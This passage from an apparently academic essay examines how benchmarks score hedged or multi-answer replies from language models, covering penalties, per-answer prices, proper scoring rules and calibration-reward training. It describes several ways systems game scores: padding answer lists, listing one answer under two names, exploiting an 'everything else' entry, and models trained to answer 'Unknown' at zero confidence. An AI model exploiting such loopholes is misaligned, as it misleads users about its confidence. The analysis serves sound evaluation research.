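Dorst and Mandelkern also distinguish having a guess from stating one. If somebody threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you will name a number, but you needn't believe it is right. A benchmark score can work like that threat. An agent that reads the grading rules and adds three cities is responding to the stakes, and its list isn't its best guess. That breaks a norm they consider basic to conversation, that people should say their best guess. The case is less clear for a model that training has changed. If training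 on a hit rate has left it with no tendency to be informative, it may have no shorter guess to conceal, and its list would then be sincere, though not very useful.

### Problems with the formula

The best list under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula depends on how many possible answers there are. If the listed answers have a total probability of $S$, adding one with probability $p$ raises the value when

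$$p > S\,(J^{1/N}-1).$$

At $J=10$ with five possible answers, a second answer has to be at least 58% as likely as the first to be worth listing. With 100 possible answers, 2.4% is enough. Suppose a system gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 3%. It should reply "Canberra" if there are three other cities and "Canberra or Sydney" if there are 98, although the other cities share the same 2% either way. This is awkward for open questions, where nobody can say how many answers are possible. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that how a question divides the possibilities affects which guess is natural, and they let $J$ change from one question to the next. That avoids the odd result, but the formula then predicts less.

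People's guesses also sometimes depart from it. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a box of 12 balls in four colours and guessed which colour would come out, naming as many colours as they liked. Almost everyone named all four when the colours were equally common, and most named only one when nine balls had the same colour. The formula fitted most boxes well. But for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last, it predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three. Naming two would have meant choosing arbitrarily between the two colours with three balls each, which would wrongly suggest that one was more likely than the other. A cap on list length can force a system to make the same arbitrary choice.

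The formula describes the speaker's trade-off and treats all false guesses as equally bad. For someone who has to act on the reply, a list of four wrong diagnoses can be much worse than a single wrong diagnosis.

### What people do when they may give several answers

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities and concluded that people make a similar trade-off, balancing accuracy against informativeness. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that researchers should judge estimates partly as communication between the person who makes them and the person who uses them, not by calibration alone.

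An experiment with eyewitnesses resembles answer lists more closely. Luna, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2011), in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy With Multiple Answers*, showed 24 people slides of a robbery and asked them 20 questions with five options each. For every question, participants chose one option, then added two more to make a list of three. They rated their confidence in both the single option and the list, then picked the one they would give as a real witness in court.

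The list always contained the single answer, so it could never be less accurate, and the researchers set no penalty for choosing the list. Participants still chose the single answer 43% of the time. In a second experiment, 20 people who saw slides of a murder chose it 34% of the time. Participants who cared only about including the correct answer would have chosen the list every time.

A short reply was also a sign of better memory, because the single answers that people chose to give were more accurate than the ones they rejected in favor of a list. A system that pads its answers removes this sign because it gives a long list whether or not it knows the answer.

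People were much worse at judging how far a list helped:

| | Single answer | List of three |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robbery | 45% | 78% |
| Average confidence, robbery | 58% | 68% |
| Accuracy, murder | 33% | 75% |
| Average rated likelihood, murder | 59% | 65% |

Three options picked at random would include the right one 60% of the time, so much of the lists' accuracy comes from their length. Participants seem to have largely ignored this. They were too confident in single answers and not confident enough in lists, even in the second experiment, where the instructions reminded them that choosing more options makes a correct choice more likely. Luna and colleagues suspect that people think they either know something or don't, and that this pushes their confidence to extremes.

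Not everyone makes the trade-off. Quillien and colleagues asked 77 people to rate guesses about the boxes instead of composing them. A model based only on the probability of being right best fitted the ratings of about half of them, who rated lists of every colour highest. People can therefore favour complete lists, as machines and scores can, and a reader can't be sure that a human speaker shares the reader's idea of a useful answer either.

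### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish standards that bear on padded lists. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" is a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" is a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest level and give way to cues in the context, so a model given a benchmark prompt that asks for one short answer could leave out its doubts without breaking the Spec.

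The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A containment check gives both kinds of right answer full marks and the other three outcomes nothing, so it preserves only the step between a hedged right answer and no answer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. It also says that a model can deceive through technically true statements and misleading implications. This is close to Grice's point about the South of France, and it rules out a full, unweighted list from a system that favours answer A.

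A reply can rate well by one standard and badly by the other. Suppose a system is 99% sure the answer is Canberra and replies "Canberra or Sydney". Under OpenAI's ranking this is the second-best outcome, because the hedged answer is right. Under the standard in Anthropic's constitution it is a fault, even though it is right, because it conveys less confidence than the system has. A flat "A" from a system that gives A a probability of 0.40 is also a fault under the constitution's standard, because it conveys too much confidence.

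### When a single answer misleads

A rule that demands one committed answer can therefore mislead readers in the way a ban on padding is meant to prevent. If a reader takes listed answers to be four times as likely as others, a system that has no idea of the answer but names one leaves the reader's belief 0.19 away from its own. When a system with the five-answer belief lists everything, the distance is 0.22, so the single answer misleads the reader nearly as much and looks more honest only because it is shorter.

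People make this mistake even without a rule. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise their answers would be. Those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, apparently because a range wide enough for them to be confident in would have been too uninformative for the questioner. Respondents who were allowed to answer "don't know" could avoid choosing between an overconfident answer and a useless one.

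Language models often don't mark their guesses as guesses. When Sadi and colleagues removed the person or thing a question was about, the share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and asking for concise ones may have discouraged some hedges. Many benchmark prompts also ask for short answers.

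Haas and colleagues' rule for SimpleQA Verified removes some of the conflict by letting a reply mention several candidates if it commits to one. A system with the five-answer belief can write "Probably A, though it could be B", which gives the grader one answer to mark and shows the reader roughly how unsure the system is. The rule doesn't help a system that finds all five answers equally likely, since it can't honestly commit to any of them.

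## Charging a stated price for each extra answer

A benchmark that wants honest replies from unsure systems has to accept lists, but it can charge for their length. The simplest way is to award one point if the list contains the correct answer and subtract a fixed price $c$ for every answer listed, with $c$ stated in the question:

$$\text{score}(L) = \text{hit}(L) - c\,|L|.$$

The expected score is then a sum with one term per answer:

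$$\sum_{i \in L} (p_i - c).$$

An answer raises the total if its probability is above $c$ and lowers it if its probability is below $c$, whatever else is on the list. The best list is therefore the threshold set of all answers with a probability above the price. For the five-answer belief used earlier (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), the expected scores are:

| Price $c$ | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E | Best list |
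|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 | All five |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.25 | A, B |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.75 | A |
| 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.65 | −1.05 | −1.50 | None |

In the last row the best reply is an empty list, which scores 0 and amounts to "I don't know".

This is Levi's rule for accepting a conclusion, but without his upper limit on the penalty. A penalty between 0.30 and 0.40 for each extra answer therefore makes "A" alone the best reply, which it never was under Levi's rule.

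### What the list tells a reader

A reader who knows that the price was 0.12 and that the system followed the incentive can infer that the system gives A, B and C more than 12% each, and D and E at most 12% each. If those five are the only possible answers, A, B and C have a total probability of at least 76%. The price also limits the list to eight answers, because nine can't all have probabilities above 12%. Under F1, the threshold depends on the system's own best expected score, which the reader doesn't know.

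The list still doesn't show how probable the system considers each answer. A system that gives the five answers probabilities of 0.74, 0.13, 0.13, 0 and 0 would also reply "A, B or C", and so would one that gives them 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, although the first strongly favours A and the second rates A, B and C as equally likely.

For set-answer questions, the same score can give one point per correct item, and the threshold for listing each item stays at $c$. Under F1, the best list for the earlier question about prize winners depended on whether B, C and D, each with a probability of 0.40, would have won together. With this score, all three are worth listing whenever $c$ is below 0.40, however likely they were to have won together, and the system doesn't have to estimate how many winners there were. However, a question with 50 correct items can earn 50 times as many points as a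 question with one, so a few such questions can dominate the average.

### Crossing out options in an examination

Examiners have used a score of this kind since the 1950s, when the psychologist Clyde Coombs and colleagues proposed elimination scoring for multiple-choice tests. Examinees cross out every option they believe to be wrong. On a question with $K$ options, they gain one point for each wrong option they cross out and lose $K-1$ points if they cross out the correct one.

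Crossing out an option with probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected score by

$$(1-p) - (K-1)\,p = 1 - Kp.$$

That is a gain if $p$ is below $1/K$, so the examinee should keep the options above $1/K$. If $n$ options remain, the score is $K-n$ when the correct one is among them and $-n$ when it isn't. This is $K$ times the per-answer score with a price of $1/K$.

With five options and the five-answer belief, the examinee should keep A and B and cross out the other three, for an expected score of 1.5 points. An examinee who guesses blindly has an expected score of zero, no matter which options they cross out.

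The evidence from real tests is mixed. Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997) compared several ways of measuring partial knowledge and found that none was best on every criterion. Vanderoost and colleagues (2018) compared a version of elimination testing with ordinary negative marking, where examinees choose one option and lose points if it is wrong. Elimination reduced guessing and anxiety but did not raise average grades. These results don't show how a language model would respond, but examinees can at least use such a score.

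In a multiple-choice exam, a natural penalty for each extra answer follows from the number of options. An open question has no fixed number of possible answers, so someone has to choose the penalty.

### Penalties for wrong answers in AI benchmarks

The best-known proposal for pricing errors in AI benchmarks comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing came up earlier. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to each question that says to answer only if more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A system whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct then expects

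$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t=0.5$, 3 points for $t=0.75$ (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for $t=0.9$.

This is the per-answer price on a different scale, because deducting $c$ points for every answer has the same effect as deducting $c/(1-c)$ points for wrong answers only, so $t$ plays the role of $c$. In the experiments in their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent rule, which Moon also tested, that gives $t$ points for abstaining and deducts nothing for mistakes. They chose it because its incentives are easier to understand.

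Kalai and colleagues point out that Indian entrance examinations and earlier versions of the American SAT also penalised mistakes. Their main addition is that the question should state the penalty. Otherwise, a cautious model does better under a high penalty and a bold one does better under a low penalty, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. A single model told the penalty could adapt and be best at every level, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing accuracy and errors across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

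They report one sign that stating the rule matters. When the question said how it would be scored, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

The proposal covers only replies that give one answer or none, and it can backfire if the grader accepts lists. Suppose a mistake loses 1 point and the grader passes any reply that contains the correct answer. With the five-answer belief, "A" has an expected score of −0.20, abstaining scores 0, and listing all five answers scores 1. Without the penalty, "A" would have an expected score of 0.40, so the penalty raises the full list's advantage over the next-best honest option from 0.60 to 1. Either the grader therefore has to reject uncommitted lists, or the penalty has to apply to each wrong answer instead of each reply.

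### What models do when mistakes cost points

Many models ignore a penalty that appears only in the prompt, as experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Moon showed. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same with 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical and science questions. They announced penalties from 1 to 100 points and allowed the models to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question, while one that never answers scores zero.

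Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to be part of training. They trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a mistake, so answering has a positive expected reward only when confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Their first test used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With $\lambda=1$, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

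Higher penalties were riskier to train with. At $\lambda=10$, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, then recovered. At $\lambda=20$, it eventually abstained on everything. A high penalty per listed answer might similarly teach a model to return empty lists before it has learned which answers are worth listing.

On competition mathematics, the model trained without a penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. The one trained with $\lambda=10$ got only 2.75% wrong but left 34% unanswered. The published rates imply these average scores:

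| Penalty in training | Wrong answers | Score if mistakes are free | Score if they cost 1 | Score if they cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each model is the best of the three under the penalty it trained on. This supports the argument that no fixed level of caution suits every use, but it required training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models. The experiment therefore does not support Kalai and colleagues' hope for one model that adapts to any stated threshold, although the models were small.

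Rewarding models for abstaining has given similar results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested the per-answer price itself, though with at most one answer per question. A correct answer earned $1-\tau$, a wrong one cost $\tau$ and abstaining scored 0, where $\tau$ is the price. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model, 2,000 trivia questions, and prices of 0.65 and 0.85:

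| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Show an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence exceeds the price | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Train a separate selector to judge the answers | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than the confidence filter and made fewer mistakes on them. But it scored −0.012 on a second set of questions that it had not trained on, slightly worse than never answering. A penalty for each extra answer can lead a system to give a good list only if the system's probabilities are accurate, and here accuracy on one kind of question didn't carry over to another.

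Training the answering model directly on the price gave no consistent gain. One possible reason is that this kind of training compares several replies to the same question. If every reply gives an answer, raising the price lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. Likewise, if a model always lists three answers, every reply loses $3c$, and the model would learn nothing from the price until it starts to vary the number of answers.

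### Two doctors with the same score

Researchers who study classifiers penalize longer lists differently. They give a list of $n$ answers $1/n$ credit if it includes the correct one, then adjust that credit for the value of caution. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) explains the adjustment with an example from Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá.

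Two doctors have to say whether patients are healthy or ill. Doctor Random picks one answer at random, and Doctor Vacuous always replies "healthy or ill". Under $1/n$ credit, Doctor Random scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while Doctor Vacuous scores 1/2 every time. Their averages are equal, but if the hospital's income depends on the score, a manager who dislikes risk will prefer Doctor Vacuous.

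To reflect this preference, Zaffalon and colleagues give a correct list of two answers more than half credit. They suggest a value between 0.65 and 0.80 and fit a curve through each end of that range. With $x = 1/n$ for a correct list and $x = 0$ for a wrong one, the curves are

$$u_{65}(x) = 1.6x - 0.6x^2, \qquad u_{80}(x) = 2.2x - 1.2x^2.$$

(Corani and Antonucci print the two formulas the wrong way round.) These scores are called utility-discounted accuracy. With only two possible answers, $u_{65}$ makes it best to name both unless the system is at least 65% sure of one, and $u_{80}$ raises that level to 80%. For the five-answer belief, the expected scores are:

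| Score | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{65}$ | 0.40 | 0.455 | 0.397 | 0.344 | 0.296 |
| $u_{80}$ | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.451 | 0.392 |

Both favour listing A and B. F1 gives credit between the two, so it can also pass for a moderate dislike of risk.

Doctor Vacuous's answer of "healthy or ill" shows the hospital that it needs another test, whereas Doctor Random's diagnosis looks like information. This is a better reason to prefer Doctor Vacuous than avoiding risk, because Doctor Random's good and bad luck largely cancel out over the thousands of patients a hospital sees. The reason also applies to a manager who doesn't mind risk.

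The amount of credit given for a hedged answer can determine which system ranks first. In *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, Corani and Mignatti (2014) predicted where marmots dig burrows in an Alpine valley. Their classifiers returned both "burrow" and "no burrow" when the prediction depended too much on the starting assumptions. The classifier that hedged least scored highest under $u_{65}$, while the one that hedged most scored highest under $u_{80}$ once it had more than about 60 training examples.

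The accuracy of ordinary guesses helps explain the reversal. Where the most cautious classifier named both answers, a standard classifier that always chose one was right about 70% of the time. Guessing would therefore average about 0.70 in these cases, which is more than the 0.65 given for naming both under the first score but less than the 0.80 given under the second.

### Who should set the price

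Corani and Antonucci say the value of a cautious answer should be set in discussion with the person who will use it. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems and users. They would rather state a threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that everyone knows what the score rewards.

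How the answers will be used sometimes suggests a price. Suppose a clinic runs a test for every diagnosis on a list, each test costs $50, and finding the right diagnosis is worth $1,000. The price per answer should then be 50/1,000, or 0.05, so the system should list every diagnosis with a probability above 5%.

A fixed penalty for each extra answer doesn't suit every use, though. Tran and colleagues describe a drone that looks for leaf diseases on farms and calls in an expert when it suspects one. If the same expert treats every disease of a given plant, a wrong diagnosis may still bring the right person. Listing a second disease of that plant would then do almost no harm, while listing a disease of another plant might require an extra visit.

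When nobody can state the costs, it may be possible to work out the price from people's choices. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, published such a procedure in September. It gives a correct list of $n$ answers a credit of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\theta + \frac{1-\theta}{n}\right),$$

where $\theta$ measures the user's tolerance of longer lists. A value of 1 gives $1/n$ credit, 1.6 gives $u_{65}$ and 2.2 gives $u_{80}$. At 3, a correct pair earns as much as a single correct answer, so the procedure searches between 1 and 3.

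The user sees a handful of real cases with the replies of two classifiers and says which classifier is better overall. One classifier always gives a single answer, and the other sometimes gives more. The program picks the cases so that the two would tie if $\theta$ were in the middle of the remaining range. For example, the first classifier might be right on 80% of the cases. The second might give a single correct answer on 65% and a pair that includes the correct answer on another 20%. They tie if a correct pair is worth 0.75, which corresponds to $\theta=2$. A user who prefers the second classifier must value a correct pair at more than 0.75, so the program next searches between 2 and 3.

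Each choice roughly halves the range, and six exact halvings would reduce it to a width of about 0.03. In tests on six datasets, no comparison needed more than 12 cases. However, Lopes de Souza and colleagues simulated the user with a program that applied the formula perfectly. Real people might change their minds or care about things the formula leaves out. Lopes de Souza and colleagues give two examples of the second problem. When both classifiers are wrong, someone might prefer the longer list because its length suggests that the prediction is unreliable, but the formula scores both lists zero. If the correct answer is "car", someone might prefer a list of three vehicles to "car" plus an animal, but the formula scores the shorter list higher.

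A benchmark author could find a price per answer in the same way. Suppose one system gives a single answer to every question and is right on 80%. Another gives two answers on a quarter of the questions and one on the rest, and its lists contain the correct answer on 85%. The second system averages 0.05 more hits and 0.25 more answers per question, so the two tie at a price of 0.20 hits per extra answer. Anyone who prefers the second system is in effect setting the price below 0.20.

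A public benchmark serves many users, who will arrive at different prices. It could include each question at several stated prices and report a score for each price. This would also test whether a system shortens its lists as the price rises, which a single price can't show.

### A budget of wrong answers

A benchmark can also limit wrong answers without deducting points for them. ProtoQA, Boratko and colleagues' set of questions about everyday situations, scores ranked lists in two ways. One score counts only the first $k$ answers. The other allows any number of answers but stops counting after $k$ wrong ones. Each correct answer earns one point for every person, out of 100, who gave it. On the question about what people do before leaving for work, washing earned 43 points and breakfast 30.

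A budget of wrong answers suits set-answer questions better than a fixed list length. A system that knows all eight planets can list them all with a budget of one wrong answer, while a limit of five answers would leave out three. But neither wrong answers within the budget nor answers listed after it runs out lower the score, so a system never has a reason to stop. On a single-answer question, a budget of $k$ wrong answers is the same as top-$k$ accuracy, because the correct answer counts only if it is among the first $k$.

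The budget does affect the order of the list. Suppose a system is 70% sure that washing is on ProtoQA's list and 95% sure of breakfast, and that the two are independent. If only one answer counts, the system should give washing, which is worth an expected 30.1 points, compared with 28.5 for breakfast. If it can continue until its first mistake, it should start with breakfast, which gives an expected 57 points from the two answers, compared with 50 if it starts with washing. A small budget therefore encourages a system to put its safest answers first, but the reader still can't tell where the serious candidates end and the unpenalized guesses begin.

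## Proper scoring rules for lists with probabilities

A system can remove this doubt by writing a probability beside each answer. Readers can then choose which candidates to take seriously, using whatever probability cutoff suits them. But the probabilities are useful only if they are the system's actual estimates, and some scores reward reporting different ones. Suppose a benchmark scores a system by the probability it gave to the correct answer. If the system's estimates are the five used earlier (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), reporting them earns 0.285 points on average, while claiming to be certain of A earns 0.40.

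### Strict propriety and the quadratic score

Write $p_i$ for the system's real probability for answer $i$, $q_i$ for the probability it states, and $S(q,y)$ for its score when answer $y$ is correct. The score is strictly proper if, for every belief $p$ and every different statement $q$,

$$\sum_i p_i\,S(p,i) \;>\; \sum_i p_i\,S(q,i).$$

Under a strictly proper score, a system gets a higher expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes than by reporting anything else. If another report can tie with the honest one but none can beat it, the score is proper but not strictly proper, as when a benchmark gives all systems the same score whatever they report.

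The quadratic score is strictly proper:

$$S(q,y) = 2q_y - \sum_i q_i^2.$$

It equals one minus the Brier score, a measure of error from weather forecasting, as Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, writes it for several possible outcomes. The proof takes one step. The expected score is $2\sum_i p_i q_i - \sum_i q_i^2$, and completing the square turns this into

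$$\sum_i p_i^2 - \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

The first sum depends only on the system's belief, so the system can't change it. The second is zero when every stated probability equals the real one and positive otherwise, so the system gets its highest expected score only by stating its real probabilities. With the five-answer belief, the expected score is 0.285 for honest probabilities, 0.20 for giving each answer a probability of 0.20, and −0.20 for claiming certainty in A.

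### Lists for open questions

An open question has no fixed set of possible answers, but the quadratic score still works if the grader treats every unlisted answer as if the system had given it probability zero. Unlisted answers then add nothing to the sum of squares, so the grader needs only the list. If the correct answer isn't on it, the system loses the sum of its squared probabilities. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains models to forecast events, uses this score for replies with a single answer. A correct answer with stated probability $q$ scores $2q-q^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$, so a stated probability of zero scores zero either way.

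On a longer list, an answer with real probability $p_i$ and stated probability $q_i$ contributes $2p_iq_i - q_i^2$ to the expected score, regardless of the other answers. An entry that states its real probability therefore adds $p_i^2$. A guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right adds 0.001 to the expected hit rate, but at most 0.000001 to this score. There is still a tiny incentive to list the guess, but readers can see its stated probability and ignore it. An entry lowers the expected score if its stated probability is more than twice the real one.

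This score is closely related to a price per answer. Suppose a benchmark tried every price $c$ from 0 to 1 and, at each price, kept only the answers whose stated probability exceeded it. An answer with stated probability $q$ stays on the list until the price reaches $q$. If $h$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, twice its average score is

$$2\int_0^q (h-c)\,dc = 2qh - q^2,$$

which is that answer's share of the quadratic score. One list with probabilities therefore does the work of a long series of questions at different prices. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the single-answer version in this way, by averaging a rescaled form of Kalai and colleagues' penalty over all confidence thresholds. Giving some thresholds more weight than others produces other strictly proper scores, as long as every threshold gets some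 weight.

For set-answer questions, the grader can add $2q_i$ for every correct item instead of just one. The system's best report for each item is still the probability that the item is correct, so it doesn't have to work out which items tend to be correct together, which it had to do under F1. The reader can't learn this from the list either.

A system can raise its expected score by listing the same answer under two names. If it lists "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" at 0.40 each and the grader credits both, its expected score is 0.32 instead of 0.16. To prevent this, the grader has to merge the two names and add their probabilities before computing the score.

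### The logarithmic score and omitted answers

The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, $S(q,y)=\ln q_y$. Stating $q$ instead of the true belief $p$ lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which was used earlier to measure how far an unweighted list misleads its reader. The divergence is zero only when $q=p$, so this score is also strictly proper. For the five-answer belief, the expected score is −1.39 for stating $p$ and −1.61 for stating equal weights.

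Claiming certainty in A gives an expected score of minus infinity, because the other possible answers get a probability of zero and the logarithm falls without limit as probability approaches zero. The same is true of any list that omits an answer the system thinks possible. If the system lists A to D but omits E, it has a 5% chance of an infinite loss, which no accuracy elsewhere can offset. On an open question, it would have to list every answer it can't rule out.

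Developers usually avoid this by treating any probability below a set minimum as equal to that minimum. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and the system believes an unlikely answer has a probability of 0.02. Stating zero for that answer lowers the system's expected score by about 0.014, but sharing the 0.02 among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities raises it by about 0.020. The system therefore gets a higher expected score by leaving the answer off. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* use the Brier score instead.

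### The trouble with "everything else"

Suppose an open list is completed with an extra entry called "everything else", which counts as correct whenever the right answer isn't on the list. The system can then raise its score by leaving answers out, because it decides what the extra entry covers. A system that lists no answers and gives "everything else" a probability of 1 is certain to be right and earns a perfect quadratic score of 1. Leaving out only some answers also raises the expected score. Listing A at 0.40 and "everything else" at 0.60 earns an expected 0.52, compared with 0.285 for the full honest list. The logarithmic score has the same fault.

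Each of these statements gives honest probabilities for its own categories. A proper scoring rule guarantees honest probabilities only when the categories are fixed in advance, and here the system can choose vague ones. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that avoids this problem when routing court letters to departments. The program can answer "none of these", but the organisation supplies the list of departments, so the program can't shorten the list to make that answer safer.

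Resin has another solution for questions with a known number of possible answers. The grader divides the leftover probability equally among the unlisted answers and then applies an ordinary score. An empty list from the five-answer system then counts as giving every answer 0.20. These are the expected scores for honest lists:

| List | Quadratic, leftover ignored | Quadratic, leftover shared | Logarithmic, leftover shared |
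|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.250 | −1.505 |
| A–B | 0.250 | 0.280 | −1.418 |
| A–C | 0.273 | 0.284 | −1.401 |
| A–D | 0.283 | 0.285 | −1.392 |
| A–E | 0.285 | 0.285 | −1.392 |

A longer honest list never scores worse, but answers after the first two improve the quadratic (Brier) score only a little. Resin recommends this score over the logarithmic score for that reason. If the probability left for unlisted answers is smaller than the probability of every listed answer, the relative increase in expected Brier score over a complete list is less than that leftover probability, whereas the logarithmic score has no such bound.

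Sharing the leftover probability creates another loophole, because listing an unlikely answer can score better than listing a more likely one. Suppose four answers have probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, and the list is limited to two entries. Listing the first at 0.50 and the last at 0.10 leaves 0.40, which the grader divides into 0.20 and 0.20. This matches all four probabilities exactly and scores 0.340, while listing the two most likely answers scores 0.335. Resin closes the loophole by removing any listed answer that has less probability than the average unlisted one and deducting a penalty.

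### Rewarding correctness and honest confidence together

Until recently, developers seldom used proper scores in reinforcement learning for language models. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, then writes one answer and its confidence $q$. With $h=1$ for a correct answer and $h=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

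$$h-(q-h)^2.$$

This equals $2qh-q^2$, so it is the open-list quadratic score for a list of one. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p^2-(p-q)^2$. The best confidence is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$, so the best answer is the most likely one. Damani and colleagues prove both results and show that other bounded proper scores can replace the squared error if the reward for correctness is large enough.

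It isn't obvious that the correctness term is necessary, since the squared error is strictly proper without it. But propriety concerns the confidence in a given answer, and here the model chooses the answer as well. A model that writes nonsense with a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to do this. The middle columns below give the expected reward for two replies from a system with the five-answer belief. The last column gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training, on questions with one of two relevant documents removed:

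| Reward | A, confidence 0.40 | Nonsense, confidence 0 | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0 | 42.5% |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 0.16 | 0 | 41.8% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | −0.08 | 0 | 23.2% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0 | 6.2% |

Accuracy fell under exactly those rewards that can score a nonsense answer higher than a real one. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. When the squared error is doubled, a real answer is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct exceeds 0.5. As expected from this threshold, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hardest questions. The same doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged on one of the two mathematics datasets but reduced it to about zero on the other.

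Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This calibration error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

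The confidences also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. The reward is highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but the model still has to learn how often that is, and this knowledge only partly carries over to new questions.

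### Multi-Answer RL

Puri and colleagues extended this method to lists in March 2026. The model writes $K$ different answers after one passage of reasoning. Their first reward, described earlier, counts the correct ones. The second also asks for a confidence $q_i$ in each answer and subtracts the average squared error:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-h_i)^2.$$

With $K$ fixed, the best confidence for each answer is its own probability, and the best list contains the $K$ most likely answers. The model gets nothing if it repeats an answer. On single-answer questions, it also loses a separate reward for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1.

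They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with $K=3$ on three datasets. DDXPlus, the source of the medical cases mentioned earlier, accepts any of several diagnoses. The modified HotPotQA questions have one answer, but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing. MBPP contains short programming tasks, each of which many different programs can solve. Coverage in the table is the number of correct answers per list, and the single-answer model produced its "lists" by replying three times:

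| | Single-answer training | Three answers | Three answers with confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, coverage | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DDXPlus, first answer correct | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| HotPotQA, coverage | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
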